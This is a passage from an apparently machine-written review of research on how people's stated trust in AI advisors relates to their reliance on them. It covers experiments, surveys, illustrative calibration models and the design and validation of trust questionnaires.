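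Even if trust were the sole cause of the correlation, its effect would be small. Agreement rates in the student support task had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. With a correlation of .25, lowering trust by half a standard deviation (about 0.3 points on the five-point scale) would lower agreement by 0.25 × 0.5 × 12.5, or about 1.6 points. If another feature of the design raised agreement by 2 points, the net effect would be an increase. The first-person hedges that Kim and colleagues tested lowered the intention to trust by a similar amount and agreement by 6 points. The comparison is rough because the scales and tasks differ, but it suggests that the hedges changed behaviour mostly in ways other than by lowering trust.

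### From one decision to the next

Trust looks like a much better guide to behaviour when people report it repeatedly. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 problems. For each one, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Two groups of 30 people answered school science questions, one with an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy and one with an overconfident AI. A third group, 20 doctors, diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

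When a person and the AI disagreed on a problem, the researchers compared whether she switched to the AI's answer with the trust rating she had given before that problem. Across the three groups, the correlation between trust and switching ranged from .796 to .949. Because the rating came first, the decision could not have influenced it.

These figures are not comparable with .25 and .425. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions in a group, calculated the share of switches at each trust rating from 0 to 10, and correlated the ratings with those shares. This averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

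An invented example shows how much difference averaging makes. Suppose people give each trust rating from 0 to 10 equally often, and the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at a rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10. With enough data, the average switch rates at the eleven ratings would lie on a straight line, giving a correlation of 1. But the correlation between the rating and each individual decision would be only about .25, so stated trust would predict individual decisions poorly even though it tracked the average perfectly.

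Pooling also mixes two patterns. Some people may always trust the AI and always follow it, while others follow it more when they trust it more. Only the second pattern would show that a person's behaviour changes with her trust. Feedback complicates this further, because seeing the AI make a mistake might lower the next trust rating and separately make the person more reluctant to switch. Asking for the rating seems to have had little effect on behaviour. When Srinivasan and Thomason left out the trust question, people switched on 49.9% of disagreements instead of 48.6%, and their accuracy barely changed.

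People accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, when they trusted it more, so higher trust did not mean better choices. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

Srinivasan and Thomason used this pattern to decide when the AI should behave differently. The AI added an explanation supporting its answer when a user's trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. The AI was simulated in most of these experiments, but in one it was a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, answering the science questions. The results below come from disagreements at moments of low or high trust, with 30 people in each group.

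| | Same AI behaviour throughout | Behaviour adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right answers rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The experiments with the simulated AI gave similar results, and most of the improvements there were statistically significant. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance. Showing people with low trust a "thinking" message before the AI answered did not help. Explanations generally helped less when the AI gave them regardless of trust.

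The ratings must therefore help predict which mistake a person is likely to make next. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the researchers compared only moments when trust was already low or high. An explanation on one problem can alter trust on the next, so the people in the adapted group who still had low trust may have differed from the low-trust people in the other group. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but it doesn't guarantee that the moments compared were alike.

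A system that adapts in this way also has to know how much its user trusts it, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate this well from the interaction so far. Their five methods used information such as the AI's recent accuracy and how it compared with the user's. In sessions set aside for testing, the estimates correlated with people's actual ratings at .25 to .51. The best method therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in trust, so a system would still need to ask users how much they trust it.

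### Ratings that registered what behaviour missed

Behaviour is not always a better measure of trust than a questionnaire. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people discussed five questions with an advisor, people's ratings were sometimes based on better information than their behaviour was.

In the first two experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and the researchers told it what to argue. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth question tested what participants had learned. Each participant got one they felt unsure about, and the chatbot always argued against their first answer. Participants found out the correct answer after each discussion in the first experiment, which had 123 students, but not in the second, which had 128.

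| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With feedback** | | | |
| Switched to its answer on the fifth question | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Would follow its advice in a real situation (1–7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| How often it said incorrect things (1–7) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| **Without feedback** | | | |
| Switched to its answer on the fifth question | 90% | 88% | 89% |
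| Would follow its advice in a real situation (1–7) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| How often it said incorrect things (1–7) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Ratings and behaviour broadly agreed when people were given feedback. If the chatbot had a bad record, people followed it less, said they would be less likely to take its advice, and knew that it had often been wrong.

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no difference to whether people followed it on the fifth question. They switched to its answer about nine times in ten, even if everything it had argued for so far was false. Their estimates of its errors partly reflected the record. People with the always-right chatbot estimated significantly fewer mistakes than other people did, but people could not tell a chatbot that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong.

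The better-informed rating was a belief about errors, though, which is not quite the same as trust. The question closest to stated trust was about following the advisor in a real situation, and without feedback the differences there were not significant. People seem to have noticed some of the mistakes without concluding that they should trust the chatbot less or stop following it.

Another reason for the gap is that the ratings and the behaviour covered different questions. Participants had felt very sure of their answers to the first four questions, and on those they did resist false arguments. When the chatbot disagreed with them without feedback, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Participants could draw on all of those conversations to estimate errors overall, whereas the fifth question measured only whether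 they applied the lesson to something they knew little about.

Uncertainty probably also explains why, with feedback, 61% of people followed an advisor that had just been wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues calculated that people this unsure of their first answer would switch about 40% of the time by chance. On the earlier questions, where people were confident, the share who gave in to the always-wrong chatbot had fallen from 56% to 35%. People may follow an advisor they have a low opinion of when they have no better idea themselves. They also rated the advisor after learning the answer to the fifth question, so their ratings drew on one more piece of evidence than their final decision did.

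A third experiment repeated the comparison with 420 students, who were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to the chatbot with a perfect record and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not significant.

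The ratings in this experiment did not exactly repeat the earlier pattern. People's estimates of how often the chatbot erred followed its record only if they had feedback. But those without feedback found the always-wrong chatbot less persuasive and more likely to be deceiving them on purpose. So in both experiments some ratings reflected the chatbot's quality when reliance did not, but they were not the same ratings each time. This evidence is only suggestive, because Jones and colleagues asked for several ratings and planned their main tests around behaviour.

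The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and everyone received feedback. On the last question, people followed a human advisor 51% of the time if she had always been right before and 45% of the time if she had been right half the time, but the difference was not significant. Yet people could clearly tell the two kinds of advisor apart, rating the frequency of errors at 2.8 for the first and 4.0 for the second. With GPT-5, the ratings and the behaviour matched again. A perfect record raised both people's willingness to follow it in real life, from 4.0 to 5.4, and the share who switched to its answer, from 55% to 90%.

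### Behaviour that changed without the ratings

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) expected that telling people where an AI fails would make them trust it more. They tested this with three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some worked with a simulated AI, and some worked with the same AI and saw short warnings about its weak points. For example, people might read that the AI was only 20% accurate on a certain type of item, or that it often confused two kinds of woodpecker.

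The study had 225 participants, about 25 in each group for each task, and each labelled 30 items. The researchers told those with an AI that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on 73% of the items they saw, because the researchers had included ten from the two types on which it did badly. The warnings appeared beside those ten.

On reviews and birds, people who had both the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone. On satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90% right, the difference was not significant. But adding warnings to the AI did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. The experiment therefore shows that an AI with warnings can help, but not how much of the help came from the warnings.

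The bird task gives the clearest sign that the warnings changed behaviour. People who had the AI but no warnings did worse on woodpeckers than people working alone, presumably because they accepted its mistakes. People who also had warnings avoided that loss. In the fake-review task, the warnings made no significant difference to how people did on the reviews they described. This is a little surprising, because every review was either genuine or fake, so someone who believed the AI was right about a type of review only 20% of the time could have reversed its answers and been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know how to use the warning.

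Ratings of trust, helpfulness and willingness to use the AI again did not differ significantly between people who saw the warnings and people who did not. With groups of about 25, the study could reliably detect only large differences within a task, so the warnings may have modestly raised or lowered the ratings. People's overall opinion of the AI may also have stayed the same. A bird-watcher who learns to ignore an AI on woodpeckers has no reason to think less of it on other birds, and may feel safer accepting its answers about them.

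People can engage more with a chatbot without trusting it more. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries talk to more and less humanlike versions of a chatbot. The most humanlike version had a name, wrote informally, varied the speed and length of its replies, and showed more warmth. Humanlike design often made people engage more, but it did not increase trust in every country, whether the researchers measured trust with a questionnaire or with a game played for real money. People also rated the humanlike version no more intelligent or competent. They may have engaged more simply because they found it more pleasant to talk to.

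### Use outside the laboratory

In everyday life people decide whether to consult an AI at all, and many of their reasons have little to do with whether its answers are right. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* trusted their instructors more but turned more readily to AI. They said that AI is available at night, that using it does not make them feel they are bothering anyone, and that nobody sees them ask a basic question. One student who called AI terrible at mathematics added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another said she used AI more than she probably should, because she could check its answers without anyone judging her.

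The sample was only eight graduate students in computer science, and reliance has a broader meaning here than in most experiments. A student can consult an AI every night and still reject half of its answers. If she checks the answers, as one participant described doing, it makes sense for her to use the AI heavily while trusting it little.

Large surveys also appear to show stated trust falling while use rises. In the annual survey of software developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share who used AI tools in their work or planned to rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who trusted the accuracy of the tools' output fell from 43% to 33%, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%.

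The general public gave similar answers in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. Across 47 countries, 66% of people said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed shortly before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, trust had since fallen while use had grown.

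Both surveys question a new sample each time, and the population of users is changing, so these figures may not show the stranger kind of dissociation, in which people trust AI less and rely on it more. Suppose that 60 people in a town use AI one year and 36 of them (60%) trust it. The next year their views are the same, but 30 more people start using it because their employers expect them to, and only 6 of these trust it. Now 42 of the 90 users (47%) trust AI. Trust among users has fallen by 13 points while use has risen by half.

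Surveys that follow the same people over time could rule this out, but they still wouldn't show whether anyone's decisions had improved. Neither survey measured whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. A developer who distrusts AI output may test every line and keep only what works, or she may paste it in anyway, and her survey answers would be the same in either case. The tools also change from year to year, so a lower rating could mean that people judge the same quality more harshly, or that they judge the tool fairly but now use it for harder work.

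The number of users also doesn't measure how much each person relies on AI tools. Someone who tries a tool once and someone who accepts its suggestions all day may both say they use it, and a developer who only plans to use one has not yet relied on AI at all. Use could therefore spread to more people while each of them accepted a smaller share of the tools' output.

Finally, people may have different things in mind when a survey asks about trust. Stack Overflow's question is fairly specific because it concerns the accuracy of the output. Someone who says she does not trust "AI" may be thinking of the companies that sell it, what they do with her data, or what it will do to her job. She could distrust AI for all of these reasons and still believe the answer on her screen is correct.

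## Why would trust fall when results improve?

People who learn where an AI fails can trust it less overall and still use it better. This is probably the most natural explanation for trust falling as results improve. But stated trust can also fall without any learning, for example because a demanding design annoys people, and people can use an AI more for reasons unrelated to trust.

### Learning where the AI fails

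Suppose a user answers questions with an AI's advice. She would get 70% of each kind of question right on her own. She follows the AI only when she believes it is more likely to be right than she is, and her stated trust is her estimate of how often it is right. The numbers in this model are invented for illustration.

A sceptical user answers 70% of questions of either type correctly on her own. She believes that the AI is right only 68% of the time, so she never follows it. She then learns that the AI is right on 90% of a type of question she can recognise, which makes up 60% of the total, and on only 20% of the rest. Her estimate of its overall accuracy falls to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62%. But she now follows it on the 60% of questions where it is more accurate than she is, and her own accuracy rises to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82%.

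An over-trusting user believes her AI is right 90% of the time, so she follows it on every question. It is actually right 75% of the time, with 90% accuracy on 70% of questions and 40% on the rest, and she can recognise which questions are which. When she learns this, her trust falls to 75% and she starts answering the AI's weak questions herself, with 70% accuracy. Her overall accuracy rises from 75% to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%.

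| Illustration | Believed accuracy of the AI | Questions on which she follows it | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical user, before | 68% | 0% | 70% |
| Sceptical user, after | 62% | 60% | 82% |
| Over-trusting user, before | 90% | 100% | 75% |
| Over-trusting user, after | 75% | 70% | 84% |

The sceptical user ends up trusting the AI less, using it more and making better decisions, a combination that was missing from the experiments. This happens only if her first estimate is between 62% and 70%. If she had started below 62%, learning about the AI would have raised her trust, and if she had started above 70%, she would have been following it all along. This narrow range may be one reason the combination is hard to find. For the over-trusting user, trust and use fall while accuracy rises, and this happens with any starting estimate above 75%.

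The fall in trust does not cause the improvement in either case. The sceptical user gains 12 points because the AI is 20 points more accurate than she is on 60% of the questions. She would have gained the same 12 points if she had started at 55% and come to trust it more.

Li and Steyvers (2026) observed learning of this kind in *Learning to Trust*. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out if it was. The AI was right half the time, and the colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

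One group had an overconfident AI, which typically stated about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. Between the first ten questions and the last ten, this group's accuracy at judging the AI rose from 55% to 87%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. Li and Steyvers described people's beliefs with the equation

log-odds of believed accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

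where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They call *b* baseline trust, and it sets how far people believe an answer given with 50% confidence. The other number, *w*, is how strongly people respond to the AI's confidence. In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while *w* rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. Converted back to probabilities, belief in an answer given with 50% confidence fell from about 65% to 13%, but belief in one given with 90% confidence rose from about 85% to nearly 99%.

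This is good evidence that people can replace a general opinion of an AI with separate judgements about its answers. It is weaker evidence about stated trust, because Li and Steyvers inferred *b* from people's decisions and never asked them how much they trusted the AI.

Older research on industrial automation found that trust was similarly selective. Lee and See call this functional specificity, meaning that a person's trust reflects what each part of a system can do. When one automatic controller in a simulated plant developed a fault, operators lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently.

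If this explanation is right, trust ratings should fall for the kinds of question the AI answers poorly and hold steady or rise for those it answers well. Annoyance or general wariness would lower ratings for all kinds of question.

### What breaks the model

The model depends on the user recognising the questions the AI is good at. Suppose the sceptical user sorts only a share *q* of each type correctly and follows the AI whenever she thinks a question is one of its strong ones. Her accuracy is then 50 + 32*q* percent. If she sorts by tossing a coin, she gets 66%, which is worse than working alone. She has to sort more than 62.5% of the questions correctly to do better than she would alone. If she realises that her cue is useless, she will ignore the AI as before, and the only change will be that she trusts it less.

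The user's strengths must also differ from the AI's. The model assumes she is equally good at every kind of question. If she got 90% of questions right where the AI is strong and 40% where it is weak, she would still average 70% on her own, but she would gain nothing from following the AI where it is strong.

A user also needs to find out when the AI was right. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants learned to discount a bad chatbot only when they received such feedback, and the researchers suspect that much everyday use of AI provides none. With some systems, people can get feedback only by using them. A sceptic can see an AI's advice without taking it, but Lee and See point out that an operator cannot see how an automatic pump controller performs while it is switched off. They suggest this as one reason trust does not fully recover after a machine improves.

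In the model, the user ignores the AI on the questions it is weak on. If each question had only two possible answers, she could do better by reversing the AI's answers to those questions. The reversed answers would be right 80% of the time and raise her overall accuracy to 86%. But people find this difficult. Li and Steyvers gave another group an AI that was more often right when it sounded unsure, and 44% of that group still had an accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 questions. Fewer than 15% of people did that badly with the other AIs. Real users probably do something between ignoring bad advice and reversing it.

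Finally, users' stated trust in a system may differ from how accurate they think it is. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Ratings of trust in each prediction correlated at .87 with estimates of its accuracy, so people seem to treat trust and accuracy as nearly the same when they judge single predictions. Participants saw different sets of cases, on which the AI did better or worse. Which set they saw accounted for 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust, but only 0.2% of the variation in answers to a questionnaire about the system as a whole. A user could therefore learn a lot about an AI's weak spots without changing her answers on a general trust scale.

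### Correcting too much trust

The over-trusting user learned both that the AI was worse than she had thought and where it was worse. If she had learned only that it was right 75% of the time, her trust would have fallen by the same 15 points. But 75% is still better than her own 70%, so she would have kept following the AI on everything and her accuracy would not have changed. In this model, correcting a user's estimate of the AI's overall accuracy helps only if it changes whether she thinks the AI is more accurate than she is. If the AI were right 65% of the time, learning this would lead her to stop using it, and her accuracy would rise by 5 points.

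Outside the model, lower trust can improve decisions by making people check the system. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation on a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it. Lee and See describe a cycle in which people monitor a highly trusted machine less, miss some of its faults and so keep trusting it. In the medical experiment, participants searched more after first-person hedges, which may have interrupted this cycle.

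Researchers can test whether a fall in trust is a correction by comparing people who started with different opinions of the AI. Those who overestimated it should lower their ratings, those who underestimated it should raise them, and both should end up near its real accuracy. Moving towards the group's average is not enough, because regression to the mean produces that without any learning. Li and Steyvers came close to this test by giving some people an underconfident AI. In that group, baseline trust rose from 0.57 to 2.5 and accuracy rose from 62% to 88%, almost the same as where the overconfident group finished. People improved about equally whether their trust had to rise or fall.

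### Noticing mistakes

A design that exposes an AI's mistakes can both improve decisions and lower trust. Suppose an AI answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and a user catches two of its ten mistakes. To her, it seems right 98% of the time. If a better display helps her catch eight, she can reject six more wrong answers, but the AI now seems right only 92% of the time.

Trust can fall because users have come to judge the AI more accurately, but it may also fall because they give mistakes too much weight. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews earlier studies and reports that failures lower trust much more than successes raise it. If each right answer adds 1 point to a user's trust and each mistake removes 3, an AI that is right 60% of the time loses 0.6 points per question on average. If it improves to 70%, it still loses 0.2 points per question, so trust keeps falling.

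Failures may not always affect trust more than successes do, however. In Li and Steyvers's model, people with an overconfident AI adjusted their baseline trust faster after the AI was wrong than after it was right (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). With an underconfident AI, the pattern reversed (0.14 and 0.51). People seem to have learned most from whichever outcome contradicted the AI's stated confidence.

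*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) also examines surprise. In this experiment, 218 people rated six job applicants with help from an algorithm's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were biased downward by 40%. After each applicant, participants said how much they trusted the algorithm and whether it had given the score they expected.

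Inaccurate scores lowered trust from 2.97 to 2.53 on a five-point scale. Once Hunsicker and colleagues accounted for violated expectations, the accuracy of the scores had no remaining effect on trust. Inaccurate scores also moved people's ratings about 12 points further from the algorithm's, but violated expectations accounted for only 5 of those points. The same mistakes therefore seem to affect attitude and behaviour partly through different processes, so one could change without the other. But people reported their surprise and their trust at the same moment, so both answers may reflect a single impression, and the researchers chose surprise as the central explanation only after registering a different plan.

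Even harmless mistakes might lower trust. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, reported that any sign of incompetence in a simulated plant's automation reduced operators' trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. This result is uncertain because FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a 2021 attempt to repeat the study as failed. Lee and See rely on the same experiments when they say that trust tends to follow an automated system's worst behaviour, so that claim needs better evidence too.

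If vivid mistakes are driving trust down, it should fall below the AI's real accuracy, rather than stopping there as it would if users were only correcting excessive trust. Trust should also change if the mistakes become more or less surprising while their number stays the same. Lee and See cite some evidence for this, including a finding that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

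### Effort and annoyance

People may give an AI a low trust rating because it is tiresome to use. A delay that gives someone time to spot a wrong answer also makes the system less pleasant, and a trust rating might reflect both. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, too much disruption can add to people's mental load and reduce their trust.

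There is little evidence that annoyance causes the drop in trust. In *To Trust or to Think*, the forcing designs significantly lowered trust only among people who enjoy mental effort, and nobody tested whether annoyance was the reason.

Annoyance should make people want to use the system less without changing how often they think it is right. The first-person hedges on medical answers only partly fit this pattern, because they lowered people's confidence in the answers as well as their desire to use the search engine. A cleaner test would add the same delay to a design that gave people no new information and no reason to think harder. If trust fell just as far while decisions stayed the same, the delay itself would be the cause.

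### Using an AI without trusting it more

People compare an AI with their alternatives, most obviously their own judgement. Lee and Moray showed in 1994 that operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended on their trust in the machine relative to their confidence in themselves. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to take manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to use automatic control.

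In Lee's dissertation, operators could run parts of a simulated plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of the controllers. These figures describe how use changed over time, so they can't be compared with the much weaker correlations between trust and reliance across different people.

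Use can rise while trust falls because it depends on how a user's trust in the AI compares with her confidence in herself. Suppose the sceptical user moves on to harder questions. Her trust in the AI drops from 68% to 62%, but her estimate of her own accuracy drops from 70% to 55%, so she now follows the AI on everything. If she is right about herself, this raises her accuracy from 55% to 62%. If she is underestimating herself and would still have got 70% right alone, it lowers her accuracy by 8 points. Low self-confidence can therefore explain more use, but it explains better decisions only when the user's doubts are justified.

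Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid that fits this account. The aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one.

Convenience and necessity can also lead people to rely on AI they don't trust, as they did for the students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*. The paper cites earlier research in which people relied on AI to save mental effort or to shift the blame for errors. None of these motives requires a good opinion of the AI's answers. They seem to explain surveys in which use rises while trust falls better than experiments in which people make fewer mistakes.

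Researchers could test whether people use the AI because it is convenient by making it slower or offering an equally accessible human tutor. If convenience is the reason, use should fall while trust in the AI's answers stays the same. To test whether low self-confidence is the reason, researchers could ask users to estimate their own accuracy and the AI's, then check whether users who rate the AI further above themselves use it more.

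### When the fall in trust is an artefact

Average trust can be lower in one version of a tool even when no user trusts it less, because that version keeps doubters who would have quit the other. Suppose two versions each have ten users with the same opinions, six who rate their trust at 4 and four who rate it at 2. One version loses three of the doubters because it is dull, and its remaining users average 3.7. The other keeps all ten, who average 3.2. If researchers count staying as reliance, the second version will appear less trusted but more used. Dropout may have contributed to the result for gig drivers in this way. If dropout is the whole explanation, the gap in trust should disappear when researchers compare everyone's ratings from before anyone quit.

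The trust question itself seems less likely to distort behaviour, since leaving it out made little difference when Srinivasan and Thomason tried it.

A rating can also change because people interpret the trust question differently. Before the sceptical user learns about the AI's weak spots, she has one answer to "How much do you trust it?", which is 68%. Afterwards she has at least three: 90% if she thinks of the questions where she follows the AI, 20% if she thinks of those where she ignores it, and 62% if she averages over all of them. Her rating could therefore rise by 22 points or fall by 48, depending only on which questions come to mind. Asking about each type of question separately would show whether her beliefs had changed or only her interpretation of the scale.

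Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their experiment. They asked "How much do you trust the algorithm?" after each applicant, and people could have taken this to mean the algorithm in general or the score they had just seen. A longer questionnaire after every three applicants gave similar results, so the ambiguity probably had little effect on their results.

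## How should a trust questionnaire be built?

People can interpret the question "How much do you trust the AI?" in different ways, so researchers often ask several narrower questions and average the answers. According to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues found 30 such questionnaires for measuring trust in technology. The review also found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, and that many of them asked only one question.

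### The scales in use

Researchers most often use a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Seven of its 12 statements express trust ("I am confident in the system") and five express distrust ("The system is deceptive"). Researchers studying AI usually replace "the system" with "the AI" and seldom check whether the checklist still works.

Only two of the 19 statements in Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) concern trust itself, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". The rest cover the system's competence, how understandable it is, its developers' intentions, the respondent's familiarity with similar systems and their general tendency to trust machines. Averaging all 19 therefore mixes trust with several of its possible causes.

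In 2023, Hoffman and colleagues published an eight-item scale specifically for explainable AI. It covers qualities such as predictability, reliability and speed, and includes one negative statement, "I am wary of the tool".

Two newer scales are short enough to use during a task. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* cuts the Jian checklist to three statements, on whether the respondent feels confident in the AI, finds it reliable and can trust it. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents ten statements about a single piece of advice, and a version with four. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote 60 candidate statements for the TAIGHA scale. Software removed the unstable and repetitive ones, leaving 28, and ten experts then rejected the less relevant of these.

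| Scale | Items | Answers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 | 1–7, "not at all" to "extremely" | "The system is deceptive" |
| Körber | 19 | 1–5, disagree to agree | "I can rely on the system" |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | 1–5, disagree to agree | "The outputs of the tool are very predictable" |
| Short form of the Jian checklist | 3 | 1–7, "not at all" to "extremely" | "The AI assistant is reliable" |
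| TAIGHA | 10, or 4 | 1–5 | "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" |

The scales also differ in how they divide trust. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) separates feelings of trust, belief in competence, belief in good intentions and honesty, and perceived risk. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) has people rate search results for believability, accuracy, trustworthiness, bias and completeness, and treats the five ratings as signs of one attitude. Respondents don't always make the distinctions that theorists do. An 11-item scale used in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) was meant to separate an AI's benevolence from its integrity, but the two correlated at .97. Respondents did distinguish competence from both.

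### How well the scales hold up

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the Jian and Hoffman scales on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said, for example, that the sky is brown.

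The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether the correlations between items match a proposed number of underlying attitudes, or factors. The CFI, a common measure of this match, should be close to 1, and many researchers want at least .95. The RMSEA and SRMR, also common, measure misfit, so lower is better. Their usual limits are about .06 and .08, respectively.

| Scale and proposed structure | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
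|---|---|---|---|
| Jian checklist, one factor | .887 | .157 | .085 |
| Hoffman scale, one factor | .986 | .073 | .021 |
| TAIGHA, trust and distrust | .98 | .07 | .03 |
| 11-item scale, competence and human-like trust | .955 | .106 | .035 |

The items on the Jian checklist fell into two groups, trust and distrust, rather than measuring one attitude. Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann found the same two groups in 2023, but they studied only a low-risk AI that valued property and always performed well. Even a two-factor model without two troublesome items ("I am wary of the AI" and "I am familiar with the AI") fitted the responses well for only one of the four kinds of video.

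*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* concludes that averaging the checklist into a single score is acceptable because the items agree so closely. Its first two studies, with 270 people each, used written descriptions of AI systems and also found two groups of items, but Cronbach's alpha, a measure of agreement between items, was .94 out of a maximum of 1. This is weak support, because two strongly related attitudes can also produce a high alpha. For example, the ten TAIGHA items together have an alpha of .95, although two factors fit them significantly better than one.

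These tests have also been rather easy. The Jian trust items averaged 4.53 for the good chatbot and 1.78 for the bad one, which got the colour of the sky wrong. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered the intention to trust by only 0.34 points on a five-point scale. A questionnaire that can distinguish the good chatbot from the bad one may still not be sensitive enough to detect a change that small.

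Kopka and colleagues also compared their scale with behaviour. Their 385 British participants read a description of symptoms, decided whether and how urgently to seek care, saw an AI's advice and decided again. Among the 146 people who had first disagreed with the AI, switching to its advice correlated at .35 with the TAIGHA trust items, .24 with the Jian checklist and .07 with a scale of general trust in technology. The first two estimates have wide and overlapping margins of error (.20 to .49 and .09 to .39), so TAIGHA's advantage over the Jian checklist is uncertain. Some of it may come from items about "following" or "relying on" the advice, because participants answered these just after choosing whether to follow it and may have been reporting that choice.

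### Is distrust a separate attitude?

Many theorists of trust between people hold that distrust is more than a lack of trust. Scharowski and colleagues draw on a scheme by Lewicki and colleagues in which a person can have high trust and high distrust at the same time. For example, someone might trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its scientific references. The factor analyses seem to support this view. In their experiment, trust and distrust correlated at −.70, whereas the correlation would be −1 if they were opposite ends of a single attitude and were measured perfectly. Positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (.41) than with distrust (−.17), while negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (.46) than with trust (−.32).

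*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* raises the possibility that the separate trust and distrust factors are an effect of wording. All the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive ones, so any habit in how people respond to statements could separate the items into two factors. Suppose a single attitude accounts for 85% of the variation in each score, and a tendency to give high or low numbers to everything accounts for the other 15%. The attitude pushes the two scores in opposite directions and the tendency pushes them in the same direction, so their correlation is .15 − .85 = −.70.

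The same habit could explain the correlations with emotions. A person who gives high numbers to everything will report more trust, more distrust, and more positive and negative feelings. This strengthens the positive correlations and weakens the negative ones, which is the pattern in the data. Wording may not be the cause, but the emotional evidence can't settle the matter. The Hoffman scale's good fit with one factor doesn't settle it either, because a single negative item can't form its own group.

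A better test of whether distrust is separate from trust would measure each with both positively and negatively worded items. For example, "I would act on this advice without worrying" expresses low distrust in positive words, and "I doubt that this advice is right" expresses low trust in negative words. Distrust is probably separate if the items group by meaning, and probably not if they group by wording.

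Someone who trusts a chatbot's poems but distrusts its references can be described as having one attitude towards each task. That description is as accurate as saying she has two attitudes towards the chatbot, and it is more informative for a designer.

It is safest to report trust and distrust scores separately, as Scharowski and colleagues advise. Suppose a warning raises each of the five distrust ratings by one point and leaves the seven trust ratings unchanged. The average of all twelve ratings, with the distrust items reversed, falls by 5/12 of a point, and the researchers report that trust fell. With separate scores, they would report that people had become warier but trusted the AI as much as before.

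### Naming what is trusted

Each of these statements could appear in a trust questionnaire, and a user could reasonably agree with some and reject the others:

- "This answer is correct."
- "This search engine answers questions about side effects reliably."
- "This search engine is reliable."
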